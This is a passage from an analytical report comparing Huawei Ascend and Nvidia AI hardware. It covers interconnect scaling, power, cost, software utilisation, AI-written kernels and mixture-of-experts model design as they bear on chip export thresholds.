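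Tensor parallelism needs much more communication between chips than data or pipeline parallelism. The chips exchange partial results twice per layer, or 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers, and each time all of them wait for the slowest. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary networks between servers can handle data and pipeline parallelism, but that many operators keep tensor and expert parallelism inside one server, where the links are faster.

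A simple formula shows why returns diminish as chips are added:

parallel efficiency = computing time / (computing time + communication time)

Suppose a job would take one chip 1,000 seconds, and the chips spend half a second communicating however many of them share it.

| Chips | Computing time (s) | Communication time (s) | Efficiency | Speed compared with one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 97% | 69 |
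| 384 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 84% | 322 |
| 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 66% | 677 |
| 8,192 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 20% | 1,608 |

The system can never run more than 2,000 times as fast as one chip, because communication alone takes half a second. Operators can raise efficiency by giving a larger system more work at once, or by overlapping communication with arithmetic. But one user's request does not get bigger when the system does, and very large training batches improve a model less per example.

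Replacing one strong chip with three that are a third as fast leaves the computing time unchanged, but efficiency is lost in communication. If a Blackwell chip computes for 9 milliseconds and communicates for 1, its efficiency is 90 per cent. The 910C's links carry 0.4 TB/s in each direction, compared with Blackwell's 0.9, so the same exchange takes 2.25 milliseconds and efficiency falls to 80 per cent. The buyer then needs about 3.4 weak chips, instead of three, to replace each Blackwell.

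### Small fast networks and large layered ones

The table compares the groups of chips that each company joins with its fastest network. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, each direction (TB/s) | All chips can send at full speed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Yes |
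| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | 1.0 | No |

Nvidia's rack is small enough for copper cables. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, and needs optical links between the racks. Zuo and colleagues report that a chip loses less than 3 per cent of its bandwidth when it communicates outside its own server.

A job that fits on 72 chips runs better on Nvidia's Blackwell rack, which has faster chips and faster links. CloudMatrix has an advantage if the job needs several hundred closely linked chips, because Nvidia's link speed drops to 0.1 TB/s outside the rack. Nvidia plans to raise its 72-chip limit to 576 in 2028.

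Huawei cannot give 8,192 chips full-speed connections to one another, so the Atlas 950 has a layered network. It joins 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups through another layer of switches. Traffic between distant chips shares links that may be congested. The advertised 1 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach distant chips more slowly.

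According to Epoch AI, Huawei has not published pairwise bandwidth (the speed between two particular chips) or bisection bandwidth (the total rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other), the two measurements that would settle this. If the network's upper layers could carry only a quarter of what the chips send, a job with mostly long-distance traffic would get 0.25 TB/s per chip, less than on CloudMatrix.

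Huawei's forecast for the Atlas 950 implies diminishing returns in training. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, said that the 8,192-chip system would train on 4.91 million tokens a second, 17 times as many as its predecessor. It has 21 times as many chips, so each would process about 20 per cent fewer tokens than the predecessor's 910C. Part of that drop may come from the chip itself rather than the network, because the new chip is slower in 16-bit arithmetic. For inference, Xu forecast a 26.5-fold gain, or about 24 per cent more per chip, helped by the 4-bit number format FP4.

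The largest version may not be on sale yet. Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024 chips, and the system Huawei exhibited in July 2026 was also that size, according to Tom's Hardware. The page lists 0.84 TB/s of bandwidth per chip in each direction, somewhat below the figure Huawei announced in 2025.

Nvidia's customers also connect thousands of chips, but through slower networks between racks. Nvidia reports that cloud companies used up to 8,192 Blackwell chips together in a recent round of MLPerf training tests.

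### Why models with many experts suit large systems

DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. In each layer that has experts, each token goes to eight of the 256 experts. Each expert therefore processes only about one token in 32, so a chip may have to read an expert's weights from memory to process just a few tokens.

Spreading the experts over more chips reduces this waste. Zuo and colleagues used 160 chips for decode, each serving 96 requests, for a total of 15,360 requests in progress. About 480 tokens therefore reached each expert at every step. With the same number of requests per chip, eight chips would send only 24 tokens to each expert, so the larger system used each weight 20 times as often per read. Each chip also stores fewer experts, which leaves more memory for users' conversations.

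Low bandwidth matters less for this traffic because the messages are small. A token sent to an expert is 7.5 KB once the chip has reduced its values to 8 bits each. Sending it takes about 0.04 microseconds at the link speed of one of the 910C's two dies. The fixed delay of crossing between cabinets is far longer, at 2.1 microseconds in Xu's figures for the Atlas 950. A system with many chips therefore needs short delays at least as much as high bandwidth.

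Zuo and colleagues measured these exchanges on CloudMatrix and compared them with published results for Nvidia's H800. With the experts spread over 256 processors, sending tokens to them took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 194 on H800s. Returning the results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on H800s. The H800s had to use the slower network between servers, so the comparison shows the benefit of a large, fast network but not how CloudMatrix would compare with a Blackwell rack.

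The measurements also show diminishing returns. As the number of dies sharing the experts rose from 8 to 256, the bandwidth each die achieved when sending tokens fell from 71 to 54 GB/s. The lower figure is about a quarter of what a die's links can carry. Zuo and colleagues call this decline a scalability bottleneck. Popular experts cause another loss, because the chips that hold them receive more work while others sit idle. Huawei's engineers ran 32 extra copies of experts to even out the load.

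Large systems can also share stored conversations. On CloudMatrix, every chip can reach a common pool of memory attached to the servers' ordinary processors. When 90 per cent of a prompt was already in the pool, prefill output was 2.28 times what it was without the pool. Using the fast network instead of the ordinary data-centre network raised output by up to 52 per cent. The shared pool suits AI agents, which send mostly the same text with each request.

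A dense model benefits less from hundreds of chips because it has no experts to spread across them, and splitting its layers by tensor parallelism means the chips must frequently exchange larger amounts of data. Nvidia's smaller group of chips with faster links suits it better.

### What the tests found

Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, tested DeepSeek R1 on CloudMatrix. They compared their results with published figures for Nvidia chips from DeepSeek and the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

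| System | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang's test | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, average in DeepSeek's service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's performance test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C achieved about 90 per cent of the H100's output at both stages, more than the gap in peak arithmetic would suggest. Using 8-bit integers barely affected the model's accuracy across 16 tests. The paper's headline prefill figure of 6,688 tokens a second is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly among the model's experts.

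Zuo and colleagues emphasise that CloudMatrix produces more tokens than the Nvidia systems per unit of peak arithmetic speed. This comparison favours Huawei in decode, where memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed. The 910C has nearly the H100's bandwidth, and for each TB/s of bandwidth it generated about 610 tokens a second, compared with 650 for the H100 and 690 in DeepSeek's H800 test. The 910C result also assumes that 70 per cent of the extra tokens the system guesses in advance are correct.

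Each chip in Huawei's system produces far fewer tokens in total when users get faster answers. At about 20 tokens a second per user, a chip handled 96 requests at once and produced 1,943 tokens a second. At 67 per user, it could handle only eight requests, and its output fell to 538 tokens a second.

These are a vendor's results, and a Huawei scientist quoted by Tom's Hardware said the company published them partly to build confidence in Chinese chips. They also compare CloudMatrix with Nvidia's Hopper chips, although Nvidia was already selling its newer Blackwell chips.

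Independent tests support the case for large groups of chips, but the evidence comes from Nvidia's hardware. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 rack gave the best results on DeepSeek V4, a newer model with many experts. The paper attributes this to the number of chips that share the rack's fastest links.

Shan and colleagues also examined a timing record from 16 of Huawei's newer 950DT processors running a smaller version of DeepSeek V4. The record showed the chips doing arithmetic and communicating at the same time. They did not publish the chip's output, but said they had performance figures and planned a comparison with the H200 and B200. The run also used too few processors to test a network meant to connect thousands of them.

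There is even less evidence about training. Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs used only several thousand of its chips, while leading developers elsewhere used hundreds of thousands.

### Power

CloudMatrix uses more than twice as much energy per operation as Nvidia's rack. The next table uses SemiAnalysis's figures, as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and memory totals calculated from the chips' specifications.

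| | Nvidia GB200 rack | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Total power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Energy per 16-bit operation (picojoules) | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |

Patel and colleagues' own article now gives slightly higher ratios of 4.1 for total power and 2.5 for energy per operation. Memory-bound work carries a smaller penalty, at 1.8 to 1.9 times the power per unit of bandwidth.

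Huawei's newer system seems to be even less efficient. Its product page lists about 100 kW for a cabinet of 64 950DT chips, which reaches 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8 and 31.1 in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 1.7 picojoules per FP8 operation and 3.2 per 16-bit operation, not counting the cabinets that hold only switches. Both figures are about four times those of the GB200 rack. If 100 kW is a cabinet's maximum draw rather than its usual draw, the real gap is smaller.

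### Failures

A system with more parts breaks down more often. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the cables and switches, fails once in five years on average. A 72-chip system would then have a failure every 25 days, a 384-chip system every five days, and an 8,192-chip system every five hours. In training, one failure can stop the whole run and send it back to its last saved state, so operators need spare chips and frequent saves.

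CloudMatrix carries another risk because it needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with a similar design in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues say its many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

Huawei has designed the Atlas 950 to cope with such failures. Its product page describes spare optical paths, and Xu said the system could detect a fault and switch paths within about 100 nanoseconds. Xu also claimed that Huawei had made optical links 100 times more reliable. These design claims date from a year before the planned release, so they are weaker evidence than a failure record from a working cluster would be.

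### Price

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. It puts the B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for the 950DT, which has no authoritative public price. At those prices, two 950DTs cost as much as one B300 and match its bandwidth, so they are a reasonable substitute for decode.

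The gap in arithmetic speed depends on the number format. In FP8 the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT but costs twice as much, so it is only 2.25 times as fast per dollar. Matching its FP8 speed takes four or five 950DTs, which cost about $90,000. If the price increases of 20 to 50 per cent that The Standard reported applied to Epoch AI's $20,000 figure for the 950DT, the B300 would also offer 1.2 to 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

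These prices leave out the cost of the larger network and building. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* compares a full Atlas 950, whose 160 cabinets reach 16,000 PFLOPS in FP4, with five Nvidia Rubin-generation racks that reach 18,000. Huawei's system would occupy about 1,000 square metres.

### Does plentiful electricity make up for inefficient chips?

Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but not power, so it can use electricity inefficiently. They note that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid.

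Electricity is a small part of the cost. A 950DT's share of its cabinet's power is about 1.6 kW, so running it all year costs about $1,100 at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Enough 950DTs to match a B300 in FP8 would cost about $4,900 a year to run, compared with about $1,400 for a Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack. Over five years, the extra electricity comes to about $18,000 and the extra chips cost $50,000, so cheap power reduces only the smaller of the two extra costs.

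Total electricity supply is not a problem at present either. The 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need a little over 2 gigawatts. Matching Nvidia's output that year with Ascend 950s would take about 46 million chips and 72 gigawatts. China could plausibly build that much generating capacity within a few years, since it is less than a tenth of the American grid's capacity of more than 1,000 gigawatts. But Huawei would have to make about 30 times as many chips as Epoch AI expects.

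Using many weak chips also worsens the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which extra electricity cannot make up for. CloudMatrix has 3.6 times as much of this memory as Nvidia's rack but only 1.7 times the arithmetic speed, so it uses about twice as much memory for the same arithmetic speed.

McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations report argued that Huawei could not build its large systems in meaningful numbers, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Council*. That now looks too pessimistic for CloudMatrix. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 Ascend systems, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) specifies that they use the 910C. If all of them have 384 chips, together they equal nearly 1,700 GB200 racks in peak 16-bit arithmetic.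 McGuire's argument fits the 8,192-chip design better, because all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 such systems.

Power would become the tighter limit if chip supply grew much faster than the grid. If China could connect 10 gigawatts of new AI data centres a year, it could power about 6.4 million 950DTs, more than four times Huawei's total output of AI chips in 2026. A single site could run short of power much sooner. Huawei's planned cluster of 64 full Atlas 950 systems would need about 820 megawatts for its compute cabinets alone, and few places have a grid connection that large.

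A country or company without spare electricity is much less able to replace strong chips with many weaker ones. With a fixed 100-megawatt supply, it could run about 690 Nvidia GB200 racks or 179 Huawei CloudMatrix systems, and the Nvidia racks would do 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic.

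## How much unused capacity can better software recover?

Developers who cannot buy faster chips can try to use more of the capacity of the chips they have. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, instructions or one another. Published runs on H800 and Ascend chips have used between 12 and 44 per cent of peak arithmetic speed, counting only the operations that the model requires.

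### The upper limit

Software cannot raise utilisation above 100 per cent, so there is a limit to what it can recover:

largest possible gain = 1 / current utilisation

Raising utilisation from 30 to 60 per cent doubles output. Raising it from 30 to 100 per cent, the most any software could achieve, increases output 3.3 times. The best chips improve by that factor in about two and a half years at the growth rate of 62 per cent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, or in about four years at Epoch AI's 36 per cent. Under a frozen limit, the hardware gap keeps growing even after software has recovered all the unused capacity.

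The table shows the utilisation a developer would need to match a rival's FP16 performance per chip, if the rival's chips run at 30 per cent utilisation. Utilisation above 100 per cent is impossible.

| Developer's chip | Needed to match a B300 | Needed to match a Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 68% | 121% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 84% | 150% |
| Nvidia H20 | 456% | 811% |

The two possible cases would both take far higher utilisation than any of the published runs achieved.

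The limit applies when the number format and the amount of work are fixed. A shorter number format raises the peak if the chip supports it, and a better-designed model needs fewer operations.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800's slow links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 in which Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in each server from 900 to 400 GB/s (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). DeepSeek's engineers therefore had to make up for slow communication between chips, but not for slow arithmetic.

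V3 has 671 billion weights, most of them in experts, which the engineers spread over 64 chips in eight servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the arithmetic. If the chips had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

The engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe to overlap computation with communication. Training passes each batch of text forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward to work out how to correct the weights. DualPipe pairs a piece of forward work with a piece of backward work from another batch. It splits each piece into four steps: computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts' calculations and returning the results. One piece can then compute while the other communicates. Computation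 and communication take about equally long, so overlapping them completely nearly doubles the speed.

DualPipe also feeds batches into the row of chips from both ends, which shortens the wait at the start and finish of each step. That wait still took 2.1 seconds of a measured 19.9-second step. The schedule uses more memory because the system must keep two copies of the model's weights.

DeepSeek also reduced the amount of traffic between servers. Chips in the same server could exchange data at about 160 GB/s in practice, but chips in different servers could manage only about 40 GB/s. A token's eight experts might sit in eight different servers, which would mean sending eight copies over the slower network. V3 therefore limits each token to experts in at most four servers. Each server receives one copy, and its faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. This halves the worst-case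 traffic between servers, but it also changes the model, which can no longer always use the eight experts with the highest scores.

This traffic also takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks for communication, leaving up to 15 per cent fewer for the model's arithmetic.

DeepSeek's engineers ran most of the arithmetic in FP8. According to Zhao and colleagues, no open-source large model had used FP8 in training before. DeepSeek's software gives a separate scale factor to each group of 128 intermediate values and each 128-by-128 block of weights, which keeps a few very large values from reducing the precision of the rest.

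They also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding FP8 products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in a test multiplication. Their software moves the running total to the chip's ordinary cores after every 128 products and continues the sum there in 32 bits. Attention and the choice of experts stayed in higher-precision formats. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 per cent of its value in 16-bit training.

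Blackwell chips apply such scale factors in hardware. DeepSeek's engineers thus reproduced part of a newer generation's advantage in software, but their method requires extra data movement, which slows the chip.

V3's training reached 43.7 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, or 38.9 per cent excluding the half of the attention arithmetic that the model does not need. The chips were further from their real limit than this because much of the work ran in FP8, and training reached only about 20 per cent of the FP8 peak.

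The H800 was an unusually good case for software because a chip can compute while it communicates, so slow communication need not hold up computation. Scheduling cannot make up for a lack of computing power in the same way. Overlap also does not make communication faster, which matters when a user wants quick answers. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, even with perfect overlap, a network of 50 GB/s per chip would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second per user. A 72-chip Blackwell rack could in theory reach about 1,200.

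Software did not increase DeepSeek's supply of chips either. The company's network design had room for 16,384 chips, but it installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints".

### Did software defeat the limit on the H20?

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes the best-known argument that software makes chip thresholds ineffective. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained the model on H20s. The model outscored open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 on several tests.

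Gupta and colleagues examined Tencent's published code to find out how. Like DeepSeek R1, Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts. Tencent trained it largely in 16-bit arithmetic and used DeepSpeed, a free Microsoft library, to split the weights and other training data across chips. The chips also exchanged data directly instead of through the servers' ordinary processors.

The slower the H20 is relative to the H100, the more software had to make up for. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, citing a hardware news site that reported a 28 per cent reduction. But the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance.

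Better software could plausibly make up for a chip being a quarter slower. If the H20 had three-quarters of the H100's speed, it would need 40 per cent utilisation to match an H100 at 30 per cent. At its actual speed, even an H20 at 100 per cent utilisation only matches an H100 at 15 per cent.

Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights per token, so each trillion tokens of training takes about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, those operations would take a single H20 about 167 years and a single H100 about 25. Tencent could still train the model by using more chips or waiting longer. The techniques in its code also work on H100s, and according to the paper, 16-bit training was already standard practice.

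Gupta and colleagues make a stronger case about memory. The H20 has more memory than most H100s and equally fast links, both of which help with large models. Tencent's model is good evidence that Chinese companies could still train competitive models under the 2023 thresholds. Tencent probably succeeded because it had enough H20s, since the software could not have made up for the chips' lower arithmetic performance.

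### The same chips with different software

Tests on identical chips measure the effect of software more cleanly. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) compared two servers with eight B300s each. One ran a production release of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, and the other ran a development build. The development build took 2.1 times as long to produce the first token on a model with 8 billion weights and 1.6 times as long on one with 70 billion.

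Total output differed much less. In 16-bit arithmetic, the servers generated about 22,900 and 20,900 tokens a second on the smaller model, a difference of 10 per cent. A poor build can therefore make a service feel slow without wasting much of its capacity.

The same tests show that software can make poor use of a new chip. The B300 has the same 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the older B200, yet it generated about 20 per cent fewer tokens on the 70-billion-weight model. On one image-recognition model, the B300 ran at less than a fifth of the B200's speed and drew only 36 per cent of its maximum power, a sign that it was mostly idle. Zand and colleagues suspect the cause is either immature Nvidia libraries or delays in launching many small operations. Until engineers fix such problems, a buyer limited to an older, well-supported chip loses less than the specifications suggest.

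Better software recovers the most capacity when the chip starts out nearly idle. Researchers at Meta sped up four kinds of model by 3.9 times on average and by up to 28 times (Lee, Golden et al., 2025, *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*). They merged small steps so that the chip waited less for instructions, used a faster attention routine and used number formats with fewer bits. They also had the models draft tokens using only some of their layers. Much of their analysis covers single requests, which leave the chip idle most of the time, so an operator who already batches many users' requests has less to gain.

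In decode, the possible gain depends on how much memory bandwidth the software already uses. In the single-user test of GLM-5 on eight B200s, the bandwidth would have allowed decoding eleven times as fast as the best conventional software and three times as fast as the fastest specialised software.

### What it costs to leave CUDA

Developers who switch from Nvidia to Huawei often start with low utilisation, because they also have to move from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Most developers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Someone has to write a fast kernel for every operation, and new models keep introducing new operations.

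*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains what this involves on Ascend. The programmer decides where data sits in the chip's memories, how to cut matrices into tiles and how to coordinate the separate units for matrix and vector arithmetic. CUDA programmers face similar decisions, but they have far more existing code to build on.

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026), a user outside Huawei, describes setting up two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One graded the answers of other models, and the other answered questions about images. Getting both to work took 12 patches to the Ascend version of vLLM. Some faults crashed the program, while others silently corrupted the model's calculations. Several appeared only with the first real request, after the program had started normally.

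Yu also had to turn off several features meant to make the system faster, because they caused errors or crashes. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes stopped with memory-address faults, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six, each stream's output had fallen roughly fivefold.

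Both services eventually gave correct results, and Yu concludes that the engineering work costs more than the hardware. The study covers one server and one software version, and Yu deliberately used models with unusual features. Huawei may since have fixed many of the faults.

Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, got about 90 per cent of an H100's output from each chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix system. They had Huawei's own engineers and tuned the system for one model, DeepSeek R1. Ascend chips can evidently perform well after that much work, but a customer with a newer model and standard software cannot count on the same performance.

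### Training on Ascend

Moving training to a new platform is harder than moving inference, because one fault can stop thousands of chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

Huawei itself had more success that year. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by its Pangu team, describes a model with 718 billion weights that performs about as well as DeepSeek R1. The team trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and raised utilisation from 18.9 to 30.0 per cent by tuning the software. The table shows utilisation after each step, calculated from the cumulative gains the team reports.

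| Change | Utilisation afterwards | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | – |
| Better use of memory | 21.9% | 16% |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 24.3% | 11% |
| Faster delivery of instructions | 28.2% | 16% |
| Merging small operations | 30.0% | 6% |

The backward pass of training uses many intermediate results from the forward pass. When memory is short, engineers often discard these results and recalculate them later. The Pangu team recalculated only results that use a lot of memory but take little time to compute, and moved some others to the servers' ordinary memory.

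The team used a schedule similar to DualPipe, but without the second copy of the weights, to run 95 per cent of the communication at the same time as arithmetic. The ordinary processors that send instructions to the Ascend chips had also fallen behind. The engineers reordered the work and removed points at which the chips had to wait for one another. They also merged small operations to reduce the number of times the chips had to access memory.

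Total output rose from 0.61 million tokens a second on 4,000 chips to 1.46 million on 6,000. Output per chip therefore rose 1.6-fold, roughly as much as Nvidia's chips improve in a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures. Huawei later refined the same methods, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35 per cent relative increase in utilisation on a smaller model.

A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute achieved a larger gain, from a lower starting point, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the team post-trained the finished model, adapting it to planning and scheduling problems, on CloudMatrix hardware with Ascend 910C chips. Utilisation was 11.7 per cent with the open-source recipe the team started from. It rose to 34.2 per cent after they divided the model differently, shared the work better between the Ascend chips and the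 ordinary processors, and rewrote slow kernels. That is a 2.9-fold gain out of a possible 8.6-fold one.

Under the original recipe, communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' working time. Traffic between experts made up only about a seventh of that communication, which the team credits to CloudMatrix's fast links. Most of the rest came from splitting layers across chips, passing results between layers and combining corrections to the weights.

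Use of the chip's arithmetic units also varied widely between operations. Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the matrix units more than 90 per cent busy. Sparse attention, which V4 uses to select the relevant parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the computing time, and the arithmetic units were mostly idle during it while the chip collected scattered pieces of data. A new model design can therefore sharply lower utilisation on a chip that handles older designs well.

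The V4-Pro post-training run shows that Ascend chips can train a model of this size stably, but post-training usually needs much less computing power than training from scratch. Pangu Ultra MoE is therefore better evidence that the chips can train a large model from scratch.

After tuning, the Ascend runs reached 30 and 34 per cent, compared with 39 to 44 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s. DeepSeek's figure is at most 1.5 times as high, and part of the difference comes from its use of FP8, which the 910C does not support. For teams capable of this much engineering, most of the remaining gap with Nvidia comes from the speed and number of the chips.

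### Can AI write the missing code?

Few engineers can write fast Ascend kernels, so several groups are trying to get AI models to write them. The models have had little to learn from because AscendC, Huawei's kernel language, is sparse in public data, according to *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026). *AscendCraft* (2026), by researchers at Nanjing University and Huawei, reports that code is very rarely correct when models write AscendC directly. The researchers' system has the model write each kernel in a simpler language first, then translate it into AscendC in stages.

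Correctness has improved quickly. Gao and colleagues summarise several projects that used different tests:

- AscendKernelGen trained a model on feedback from real chips. For kernels of medium difficulty, the share that compiled within ten attempts rose from zero to 95.5 per cent.
- EvoKernel, which stores lessons from earlier attempts, raised the share of correct kernels from 11 to 83 per cent.
- AscendOptimizer worked on 127 existing kernels and made them 1.19 times as fast on average.

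Kernels that combine several operations remain difficult. *AgenticCANN* (2026) reports usable code in 90 to 100 per cent of cases for simple operations and normalisation, but in only 56 per cent for combined ones. Its best result was a 6.65-fold speed-up on kernels for a small Pangu model with a billion weights.

Large speed-ups are less common when the original code already works well. The Shenzhen institute's *AscendGYM* (2026) tests whether AI agents can speed up working kernels from real training and inference jobs. The team tested leading models with several agent programs on 17 basic kernels. About 70 per cent of the combinations averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. The team has not yet published results for the 31 harder kernels, where there may be more to gain.

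A faster kernel also speeds up only its own share of the work. In one example from *AscendGYM*, a normalisation kernel takes up 8.8 per cent of a small model's computing time, so doubling its speed would save 4.4 per cent of the total. Better code cannot remove every bottleneck in the chip either. Gao and colleagues calculated the shortest time the hardware allows for each of 1,060 test cases. Data movement set the limit in 63 per cent of them, and matrix arithmetic in 11 per cent.

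For now, AI agents seem more useful for writing new kernels than for speeding up kernels that experts have already tuned. Huawei has released the CANNBot-CAKE agents in its official code repository, designed to write a kernel, install it and test it on a real chip. If such tools become reliable, they could spare customers much of the patching that Yu had to do, and new model designs would run well on Ascend sooner.

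## How far can model design reduce the work the hardware must do?

Better code lets a chip do more of the arithmetic it is capable of, while a better-designed model needs less arithmetic. The two changes affect different parts of the same formula:

time = operations the model needs / (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation cannot rise above 100 per cent, but there is no comparable limit on how far model design can reduce the number of operations needed. If a new design gives equally good answers with a tenth of the operations, an H20 running it can finish as quickly as a chip ten times as fast running the old design. Such designs usually need more memory or more traffic between chips, or lose some accuracy. Gupta and colleagues list two of these methods, mixture-of-experts and shorter number formats, among the reasons why chip thresholds fail. A method helps a restricted buyer more if it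 saves the resource that the buyer lacks.

### Mixture-of-experts saves arithmetic and costs memory

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores each layer's experts for every token, and the chip runs only the few with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model with 384 experts per layer. Each token uses six of them, plus one that all tokens share, so it uses only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights.

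The saving in training is large. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 needs about 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that they consider no better. The companies used different training data, so the design may not account for the whole difference. Training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. Llama 3 70B needed two-thirds as many, although V4-Pro has 23 times as many weights in total.

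But Patel and Singh point out that the system has to store all the experts, because it may need any of them for the next token. V3 needs 37 per cent less arithmetic per token than the dense Qwen 72B but has nine times as many weights to store.

The saving in memory bandwidth shrinks as more people use the system at once. For one user, the chip reads 1.6 per cent of V4-Pro's routed experts. If 64 users' tokens are routed to experts at random, the chip reads about 63 per cent of them and uses each for only one or two tokens.

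Keeping the experts in a server's ordinary memory reduces the memory cost, because ordinary memory is much cheaper than HBM, though slower. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with a single consumer graphics card, can run V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person but too slow for a large service. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model that keeps lookup tables with 196 billion weights in ordinary memory and searches them by short sequences of tokens. Since the text alone determines which entries the model needs, the system can fetch them before the chip reaches the layer that uses them. This design suits a country that can make plenty of ordinary memory but little HBM.

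Experts also increase the traffic between chips. DeepSeek's engineers derived a test for whether a chip can hide this traffic behind its arithmetic. If a token's state has h numbers and an expert has width d, the expert performs 6 × h × d operations on it, and sending the token there and back moves 3 × h bytes. The chip need not wait if

peak speed / link speed ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, so the threshold is 6,144 operations per byte. The table applies the test to several chips, using their peak FP8 speeds and one-way link speeds.

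| Chip | Operations per byte, fastest links | Operations per byte, 50 GB/s network |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 660 | 5,900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 9,900 | 39,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,400 | 39,600 |
| Nvidia B200 | 5,000 | 90,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 9,700 | 350,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Slow chips can hide communication behind computation most easily, because their arithmetic takes longer and leaves more time to move data. An H20 could barely hide its traffic on an ordinary network between servers. The H800 cannot do so even inside its own server, which fits the trouble DeepSeek had with it. Real workloads run below peak speed, so a chip slightly above the threshold may still hide its traffic in practice.

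### Compressed attention saves memory and costs arithmetic

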